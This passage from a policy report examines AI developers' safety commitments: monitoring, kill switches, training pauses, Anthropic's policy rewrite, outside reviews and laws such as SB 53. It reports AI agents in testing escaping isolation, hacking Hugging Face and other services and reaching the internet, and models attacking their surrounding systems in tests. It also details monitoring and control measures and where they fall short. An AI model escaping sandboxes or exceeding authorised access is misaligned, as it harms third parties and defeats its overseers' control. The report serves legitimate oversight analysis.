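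## What to do before release and when safeguards are not ready

The developer in the worked example was deciding whether to offer a finished model to customers. A model can cause harm well before that point. Someone can steal it during training, and it may do things nobody authorised while the developer tests it or uses it for its own work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A commitment that takes effect only at release can't prevent such harm.

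### Which duties apply at which stage

OpenAI's framework ranks dangerous models as High or Critical. In April 2025, OpenAI described a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that opens new routes. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) classes a model as Critical for cyberattacks if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working exploits for them. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

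The level determines when safeguards are due.

| | During training and internal use | Before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Security controls | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Critical | Security controls, plus safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The same standard, for outside users |

OpenAI applies the Critical duty "irrespective of deployment plans", so it cannot avoid the duty by keeping a model for its own staff.

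In July 2026 this duty did not yet cover any OpenAI model, because the company designated its first Critical-level model, Astra, in September. OpenAI monitored some of its internal work, but not the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained this by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI later tested the safeguards that its commercial models had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. If that is right, the company already had adequate safeguards but was not using them where they were needed. This is partly excusable because measuring what a model can do often requires switching off some of its safeguards, but doing so makes the controls around the test more important.

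A duty that begins at the Critical level starts late, because someone must first test the model to learn that it is Critical. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra on 7 August 2026, when it could not yet rule out the Critical level, and confirmed the rating on 1 September. Acting before it was certain put the controls in place more than three weeks sooner, though Astra already had the ability before anyone measured it.

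OpenAI had released the first model it treated as High for cyberattacks only six months earlier, in February. RAND's level 3 controls take at least six months to introduce, so a developer that wants them in place for its first Critical model should start work on them no later than its first High model.

Internal use deserves more attention than most frameworks give it. According to ITHome's summary in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI's November policy lets staff give a model access to the internet, Slack, source code and internal infrastructure. Such a model may have access to more of the company's systems than any customer's copy would. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave, and relies more on the model's own conduct as its access widens. The company monitors all internal use that involves tools.

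The same policy is less firm about who decides whether protections are sufficient at each stage. An internal advisory group "may" review the company's judgement. For major releases, a board committee has the authority to hold a model back until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI (2025). A drafter should give such a committee explicit power over internal use too. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover internal models only if the company thinks they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

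### Requirements with numbers

After the July break-in, OpenAI announced requirements that were much more specific than "sufficiently minimize". Every figure in the table comes from the company.

| Requirement | Figure | What the figure is | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No live internet during frontier training | – | A rule | OpenAI's own attack tests |
| Alert after concerning activity | 30 minutes | A target | About 30 minutes in a replay of the July incident, within 15 minutes in September |
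| Computing spent on monitoring | About 20% of the computing it monitors | An estimate | Varies widely between kinds of work |
| End of output after an order to stop | 35 seconds | A stated maximum, with a goal of zero | No independent results |

An auditor could check OpenAI's ban on live internet access during frontier model training by examining the connections. OpenAI announced the ban in October and plans to keep it until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company did not describe what those improvements would look like, so the ban has no defined end. The isolation is also incomplete, because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. OpenAI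 had its own agents attack the barriers, and they found weaknesses that the company says it has fixed.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the 30-minute alert as something OpenAI "aims" to achieve. The 30 minutes start when the monitoring system detects the activity, so the target does not apply to anything the system misses. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

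Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports the two measurements. When OpenAI replayed its records of the July incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened in July. An unplanned incident on 20 September was a better test. A model in training reached the live internet, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. A staff member began investigating the alert three minutes later.

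The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. By far the longest delay came after a person had seen the alert, and the 30-minute target does not cover it.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for halting research work. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the system takes 35 seconds from receiving an order to the point when the model can produce nothing more. If Control Room goes out of service, all the work that depends on it also stops, which is the safer default. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used the system or how many false alarms have led to a stop.

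If the alert and the staff's review each take their full 30 minutes, the whole process lasts 60 minutes and 35 seconds, so eliminating the 35-second last step would shorten it by only about 1%. A commitment to limit the time from a model's first unauthorised act to its last output would be more useful than a limit on the last step alone. An outside team could measure this time by staging incidents without warning the people on duty.

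OpenAI's 20% estimate applies only to the computing that it monitors, although Constantin describes it as a fifth of the machine. If OpenAI monitored 40% of its computing, monitoring would add 8% to the total. The figure shows that monitoring is expensive, which may discourage smaller developers from copying it, but it does not measure how much monitoring catches.

These requirements have most of the parts of a checkable commitment. The monitoring requirement has a clear trigger, because it covers all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. But if alerts took 50 minutes instead of 30, OpenAI would miss its own target without any consequence. The company also announced the requirements in blog posts, which it can contradict in a later post. At the end of September, it published guidelines that cover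 only reinforcement learning and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to The Indian Express.

On 16 October, three American agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary practices for training and evaluating AI agents. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise developers to assess the risk before each training run, and to start or resume only when leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. This would make someone responsible for the decision to resume, but the people who want the training run to go ahead would still decide how much risk is acceptable.

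### Pausing training

A developer whose safeguards are not ready can stop training until they are. OpenAI did so twice in 2026.

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and decided case by case which could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs were still paused on 1 September. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, said staff would have to wait "as long as it takes" for their work to meet the new requirements (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes her at more length).

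In the second pause, after the incident of 20 September, OpenAI stopped certain training, evaluation and other work with tools for its most capable models. It restarted training on 1 October. Anthropic reported in August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's pause in August covered much less than all training. The company continued smaller training runs and evaluations, partly because it needed them to test the new safeguards. That is reasonable, but a promise to "pause" with no stated scope could mean anything from stopping one experiment to closing the data centre.

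OpenAI also wrote the conditions for ending the August pause during the pause itself. It restarted its largest run once its new requirements were in place, and 23 days later a model in training reached the internet. The requirements did some good, since the monitoring worked. But OpenAI had evidently judged the model's isolation adequate when it was not, and outsiders could not have disputed that judgement beforehand because the requirements had no published threshold for passing.

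These cases weaken the claim that competition makes it impossible for a leading developer to stop, but they do not show that one would stop for long. The better-documented pauses lasted days or weeks, whereas building level 3 security takes at least six months. The developer would be under far more pressure to resume in the fifth month than in the second week.

A halt clause, the part of a framework that obliges the developer to stop, can settle most of this in advance. One version, with invented figures, might read:

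> If a model gains access to any outside system without authorisation, we will stop all training and internal use of that model, and of any more capable one, within an hour. Any member of the safety team can order this. We will announce the pause within seven days. We will resume only after an outside team has tried and failed 100 times to repeat the failure on the repaired system, and the board's safety committee has approved.

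If the attempts are independent, 100 failures put the chance of success per attempt below about 3%. The clause lets one person stop the work but requires a committee to restart it, because a needless pause would lose a few days, while a needless restart could do much more harm. It also removes the uncertainty that delayed the shutdown in September. However, people have a reason not to report an event that triggers a disruptive response, so the developer would need automatic records that its staff cannot edit.

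### Withholding a model or restricting access

OpenAI is holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, and cites it as an example of a model that needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

OpenAI had examined a similar question with the original Astra, using tests modelled on the July incident to see whether a model would attack the systems around it instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of the tests, and Astra did so in none. The trouble with GPT-6.1 suggests that a good result for one model is weak evidence about the next, even within the same family, so each model needs its own tests.

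When a developer withholds a model from customers, its weights can still be stolen, and staff who use it internally are still exposed to the risks that made it unfit for release. If the model takes actions it isn't authorized to take, internal use may be the most dangerous kind because of the access the model has inside the company. A commitment to withhold a model should therefore specify what the developer may do with it in the meantime.

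A developer can also release a model only to some people, as OpenAI did with its tiers of access for Astra and with GPT-6 Cyber. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped OpenAI's researchers develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Restricting access addresses the risk of misuse by customers, but it does not protect against theft or against a model that acts without authority while working for an approved user.

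### Rewriting OpenAI's framework

A developer whose safeguards fall short of its commitment can also change the commitment. OpenAI said in August that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release, and to reflect what future models can do. The July incident had exposed a gap in the framework, so a revision could well make the commitment stronger.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has finished the revision. The company was still working on codifying its training practices at the end of September. On 5 November it rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", a rating that could come from the 2025 framework or from a new one that kept the same labels. Until OpenAI publishes a replacement, the 2025 text is the standard for judging its conduct.

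It is also somewhat unclear who does this work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team still exists.

OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements such as those of the EU's AI Act. It explains that the Preparedness Framework may go beyond the law and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. If regulators enforce only the compliance documents, a company's most ambitious promises would be the easiest to withdraw, because it could weaken its voluntary policy without breaking any law.

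### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic changed its commitment more openly than any other developer. In its first policy, from September 2023, it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

Anthropic's old policy would have stopped a model that was too dangerous. Under the new one, Anthropic can report that the risk is too high and still release the model, provided it explains why. Two kinds of document partly replace the old policy. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and policy. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain why the company decided to go ahead. Anthropic also kept a few unconditional commitments, such as maintaining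 its ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic's main argument, about collective action, is that a careful company that stops alone lets careless ones take the lead. It adds that the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

Whether this is right depends on how rivals respond. Suppose a careful developer's models pose a risk of 0.1% a year and its rivals' models together pose 0.8%. If the careful developer stops, it removes 0.1 percentage points of risk, but the total still rises if its customers and researchers move to the rivals and increase the rivals' risk by more than an eighth. Nobody has measured this effect, and it could go the other way. GovAI suggests that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted others to tackle the shared problem. Any developer that thinks it is more careful than the rest can also make the argument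 against pausing, and that probably includes most developers.

Anthropic's second argument is that its old policy discouraged honesty, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Later events give this some support, since Anthropic declared in November that it had met its research threshold, once doing so no longer required state-level security. Early admissions are valuable, but mainly if someone then acts on them.

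Critics have replied that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation, which an alarming Risk Report is unlikely to do. Others have lost trust in the company because it never corrected readers who took the old promise as binding. GovAI also points out that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says that sufficient regulation does not look likely.

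GovAI's analysts were negative at first but became more positive. They see three choices for a company that cannot meet its own standard alone. It could keep its promise to pause and actually do so, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but invoke an exception, which would tempt it to claim that its models added little risk. Or it could openly drop the promise and publish more about its reasoning, which is the option they prefer. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to actually pause.

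They may have overlooked a fourth choice, which is to keep a smaller promise. Anthropic could have committed to stop if it failed to maintain the ASL-3 protections it already had. GovAI notes that it is unclear whether the company would pause in that situation under the new policy. Such a clause would barely constrain the company while the protections worked, and competition is a poor excuse for dropping safeguards that a company has already built. GovAI proposes other modest additions, including a minimum level of staff or investment for the roadmap's goals and board approval for models above a certain capability.

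Version 3.1, from April, clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Every company has that freedom, so this adds no commitment, but some readers had thought Anthropic had ruled pauses out. Anthropic used the freedom in the autumn, when it delayed training its next model. The roadmap had also produced its first results by 2 April. Anthropic had launched its "moonshot" security projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is an easy goal to meet, and the company replaced it with more detailed goals.

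GovAI also worried that other developers would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The Future of Life Institute's criticism of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta on this point partly supports this worry. But the rewrite cannot explain every weakened promise, because in April 2025, before that rewrite, OpenAI had made its safeguards depend partly on rivals' behaviour.

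### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all let a rival's conduct affect what they require of themselves, under quite different conditions.

| | What a rival has to do | What the company may then do | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own requirements | It must confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival |
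| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Protect a similar model no better than Google does | Treat its existing security as adequate | Its own judgement |
| Anthropic, 2024 to early 2026 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards | It must invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Fail to adopt the stronger measures recommended for the industry | Stay at its own lower baseline, unless it has a clear lead | It must keep its ASL-3 protections |

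In 2023, Anthropic's exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of its policy, from October 2024, extended the exception to any rival on course to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The promise to pause had therefore been conditional for more than a year before Anthropic withdrew it, although the condition was in a footnote.

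The 2026 version also reverses the default. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals lagged behind. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it is clearly ahead. The two rules could in theory produce the same safeguards, but Anthropic previously had to take a visible step before it could do less, and now it can do less by changing nothing.

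OpenAI's clause has the best protections of the four, because the company must announce that it is using the clause and remain stricter than the rival. But it is easy to be stricter than a developer with almost no safeguards. The test of overall risk may not prevent much either, since one more poorly guarded model adds little risk once an equally dangerous one is freely available. Google DeepMind's clause is looser because it lets the company merely match its rivals.

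One Anthropic clause works in the opposite direction. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards are more effective, and it could introduce them at a similar cost, it commits to making a significant effort to match them. A competitor that discovers a better filter would improve Anthropic's models as well as its own, although the terms "significant effort" and "similar cost" leave Anthropic plenty of discretion.

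All these clauses require a company to know how well its rivals protect their models, but developers keep most of that secret. This makes it hard for a company that wants to relax its safeguards to prove that a rival's are worse, or for outsiders to disprove it. A drafter could reduce the problem by requiring the company to name the rival's model and the missing safeguard, publish its evidence before relaxing anything, and restore its original safeguards after six months unless it can make the case again.

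## How outsiders can check that a commitment was kept

Customers, researchers and regulators face the same secrecy as rival companies when they try to check whether a developer has kept its commitments. This secrecy hinders some checks more than others. Anyone with an account can test whether a model answers a question it is supposed to refuse, but they can't use the account to find out how many engineers have access to the weights.

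| The developer's claim | Access needed to check it | What an ordinary customer can find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model refuses to help make a pathogen | An account, and permission to attack the model | Some failures, but not how rare they are |
| Classifiers screen every request | Logs and settings | Whether the service blocks some requests |
| Only vetted customers get looser limits | Vetting records | Whether an unvetted account gets them too |
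| Few people can read the weights | Inspection of the company's systems and access records | Nothing |
| A criminal gang could not steal the weights | Attack tests inside the company, or their full results | Nothing, unless a theft becomes public |
| Staff monitor internal models | Logs and staged incidents | Nothing, unless a model reaches someone else's systems |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | The estimates behind the judgement, including the one for theft, and the limit | The company's conclusion |
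| The company followed its own framework | Records of its decisions | Missing documents and missed dates |

Outsiders have had most success checking commitments about system behaviour. Bengio and colleagues describe a study that invited the public to try prompt injection and collected more than 60,000 successful attacks. But finding failures is easier than measuring how well a safeguard works, and Bengio and colleagues warn of important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world. Developers change their models so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions.

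A customer also can't test the versions that approved users or staff work with. The model that broke into Hugging Face was running inside OpenAI without the protections of its commercial models, so tests of the public service would not have revealed the problem. A researcher who sends forty questions about pathogens also looks like the novice the developer wants to ban. A developer that welcomes outside testing therefore has to promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith and report what they find.

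### The White House commitments

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. One commitment was to protect unreleased model weights, including by limiting access and running a programme to detect insider threats. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on whether they had done what they promised.

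The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, three of them about weights, and kept to the White House's wording. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, so leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for every company, giving 480 answers each. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

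The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Of the eight commitments, weight security had the lowest average. Eleven companies scored zero on it, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, while the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) got credit for two of the three questions. The paper gives two different averages for weight security, 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. Only 17% is consistent with the other numbers, because with eleven of the 16 companies at zero and the rest at no more than two out of three, the average can't exceed 20.8%.

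Some of these companies largely do not develop models, so they had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues treat this as a fault in the commitments, which were the same for every company. Some companies also benefited from this, because those that make no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking and similar measures, which helped raise the average to 92%. The evidence is also two years old and predates the account of ASL-3 security that Anthropic published five months after the study's cut-off date.

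### When a company publishes nothing

A zero in the study means the researchers found no adequate document, not that they found poor protection. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could guard its weights well, publish nothing about it and still keep its word. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that full disclosure of security measures could undermine security.

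A company's failure to publish evidence that it protects its weights is a stronger sign of poor protection when most well-protected companies do publish. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of 100 companies protect their weights well and 30 of those publish evidence, while four of the 40 that protect them badly publish something that looks convincing. Of the 66 companies that publish nothing, 30 are well protected, so a silent company has a 45% chance of good protection, compared with 60% across all 100 companies. If 54 of the 60 well-protected companies published evidence, the chance for a silent company would fall to 14%.

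The fear of helping thieves only partly explains why companies withhold this information. For each of the three questions on weights, at least one company had disclosed enough to satisfy it, apparently without thinking this dangerous. Only Anthropic had disclosed that it had a programme against insider threats, and it is hard to see how knowing this would help a thief.

A published description of a protection does not prove that it works. OpenAI's test environment was supposed to be isolated, but an agent escaped from it in July 2026. The following month, state attorneys general sent the company a letter criticising it for failing to confirm that the environment was actually isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

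### Who else gets to look

Most public evidence comes from developers, in system cards (the reports they publish with new models) and, in Anthropic's case, in Risk Reports. These documents are useful because they put claims on record that someone may later disprove. But the developer chooses the tests and decides what to leave out. Anthropic allows itself to redact material for legal reasons and to protect trade secrets, public safety and privacy, among other things. It promises to acknowledge each redaction and aims to justify it briefly, but readers still can't tell whether the missing material would change their conclusions.

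At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full version. For models above its research threshold, the company must also have an outside reviewer examine it, but only if the redactions are too heavy for a public reader to meaningfully assess the conclusions. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the redactions are that heavy. The Trust can also request a review at any time, but it had not done so for the August report when *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on that report, went online.

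Anthropic's rules on who may review are fairly strict. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their managers can't have a financial interest in the company, and the reviewers and managers can't have close personal relationships with its staff. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company with weak safeguards could pass if its reports came out on time and the right people approved them.

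Governments can test models too. According to Semafor, the White House asks leading developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, and has discussed a framework for evaluating cyber risks with OpenAI and Anthropic. It does not plan to publish the details. AI safety advocates have criticised the secrecy, and Semafor's columnist concedes that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. But he argues that the real purpose is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. That may be a good reason for the tests, but the secrecy means that the public can't treat a model's release as evidence that it passed. Testing 30 days before release is also too late to affect how staff use the model during development.

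In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match this. Embedded evaluators could see problems that never reach a report, such as a monitoring system switched off for a week. But they might become reluctant to criticise people they work with every day. The value of the arrangement will depend on its terms, especially which systems the evaluators can examine, who can remove them and what they can publish without permission.

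Employees already have much of this access. Anthropic lets them report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the officer in charge of the policy, and promises to protect them from retaliation. It also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. Whistleblowing works only if someone recognises a problem and is willing to risk their career to report it, and many employees own shares that would lose value if they did. California alleges that OpenAI discouraged staff from raising safety concerns, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

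### A completed review

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, starting with a pilot in October 2025 (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). For the pilot, METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts, and a reviewer needs both to judge whether the redactions matter.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, is the best example of what a reviewer can add. Anthropic had claimed in February that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any of the company's less capable models, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher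 within three months. Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met this threshold.

METR saw the survey questions, Anthropic's internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring of research speed. It also used material from an earlier review, including five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of another report, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions.

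This access exposed an error. Anthropic had already disclosed that five of the 16 employees first gave answers that implied a higher risk, and that when it followed up, it found they had misunderstood the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model. Its correspondence with METR revealed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and expected the company to correct its report.

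A larger flaw in the survey was that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 40% and those who put it at 0.1% would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%. It also thought that staff might have been more likely to give reassuring answers because they could see from the survey's title and opening statement that their answers would help rule a higher safety level in or out.

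METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR based its judgment of the risk partly on its own tests, and partly on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Such a record of use is not available when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

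METR received only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with the five employees. It did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons, or whether Anthropic was right to withhold the supporting evidence from the public. It lacked the expertise to investigate the assumption that AI research is the field where such dangers will appear first. The review was about what the model could do, so it provides no evidence on whether the weights were well protected or the filters worked.

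The review took 63 days from its official start to publication. Anthropic's current policy asks for reviewers' public comments within 30 days, which may be too short for this much correspondence. The company had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it removed nothing. It also let METR announce that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if the result had never appeared. METR wants to limit such control to redactions in future. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy moves in that direction by letting reviewers publish anything that is not confidential, including criticism of how the company treated them.

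### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the text quoted by METR. It applies to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, Fortune (2026) reported. The framework must describe how the company reduces catastrophic risks and secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The law does not set a required level of security, so a company must follow the security measures it describes, but those measures can be modest.

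SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. As enacted in 2025, it counts the theft of weights or a loss of control over a model as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer whose most dangerous model was stolen might therefore owe the state no report under that definition until somebody was hurt. The July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed voluntarily, also fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

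The state could still investigate. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a formal demand for information from OpenAI in late September. On 16 November the state sued. NPR reports that the state alleges OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, officials who could compel answers learned of more incidents than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

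Compelling a company to answer questions also has limits. The Attorney General's office complains that OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions" about such incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the state, and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state has not yet proved its allegations.

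The European Union has stronger tools. Its AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable models, which they can meet by voluntarily following the Code of Practice. Signatories commit to safety mitigations that keep severe risks at an acceptable level, and to security mitigations against the types of attacker they must specify. They also report on each model to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator sees details that the public does not. The Code, as quoted by METR, also requires at least one risk level that the model has not yet reached. This keeps a company from running out of thresholds as its models become more dangerous.

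Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. But the Commission would have to decide what counts as an acceptable risk before it could punish a company for exceeding it.

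New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will require audits from 2028. If its auditors can inspect systems as well as paperwork, they could check claims about weights that ordinary customers have no evidence for.

### Why vague promises are safer

A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks can penalise the more careful of two developers. Suppose SB 53 covers both, and an outside team tests their safeguards.

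| | Developer A | Developer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What its framework promises | To block 95% of a set of dangerous biology requests | To apply "appropriate safeguards" |
| What the test finds | It blocks 93% | It blocks 60% |
| Can anyone show a breach? | Yes | Probably not |

A has a legal problem even though its customers are much safer. Its lawyers will probably suggest that the next version of the framework promise "appropriate safeguards" too. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that under SB 53 "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

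The fine probably has little to do with this, since a penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. But a company that wrote specific safety rules risks an official finding that it broke them, which would bring bad publicity and could help other people sue.

Besides setting a minimum level of detail, a state can correct this by holding companies to a standard they did not write. California is trying to do this with a lawsuit under consumer protection and public nuisance law, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. The nuisance claim concerns danger to the public rather than the wording of a framework. Attorney General Rob Bonta compared AI to cars and toys, and argued that nobody should build or test dangerous things "without proper safeguards". "Proper" is no more exact than "appropriate",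 but a judge would decide what it means instead of the company. If the state wins on that basis, Developer B would have less to gain from its vague promise.

### Two disputed releases

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that the company appeared to have released it without them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, described the case as a possible first test of SB 53.

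OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said its safety report, published with the model, had clarified the intended meaning. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

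Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that the model lacked this autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test, and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its internal advisory group. It was more cautious about cybersecurity, where it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but applied the safeguards for High models because it could not rule that out. Applying the same rule to autonomy might well have required the disputed safeguards.

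The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, so outsiders could not tell whether the state accepted OpenAI's interpretation. The timing of the clarification is the weakest part of the company's defence. If a developer can decide what an unclear rule means on the day it releases a model, the rule hardly constrains that release. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the framework a month earlier, when readers could have objected.

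In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. It commits the company to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and assigning it a tier from one to three for each. Every tier has its own mitigations. The company then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that none of the three system cards mentioned the tiers.

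OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It called its older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. It had assessed the models under the older framework and rated Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks. But the Midas Project objected that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the July incident had made prominent.

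This accusation is easier to check, because anyone can search three documents for a missing rating. A search wouldn't show whether OpenAI never assigned the tiers or assigned them and kept them private. Either way, outsiders can't tell whether the company applied the right mitigations, because each tier determines which ones it has committed to. A state official could settle the question by asking for the records.

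Neither dispute had produced a public ruling by the time California sued OpenAI in November, so companies still have little guidance on how a court would read an ambiguous framework, or whether it would accept one framework's assessment in place of another's.

### Secret details, published findings

Some secrecy protects the public. A plan of the network that holds the weights would help a thief, and a developer could train its model to pass a government test if it knew the questions. One proposal for dealing with this is to let auditors see the details and publish only their findings. Applied to mitigation commitments, it could work like this:

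| What the auditor examines | What it could publish |
| --- | --- |
| Records of who can read the weights | The approximate number of people |
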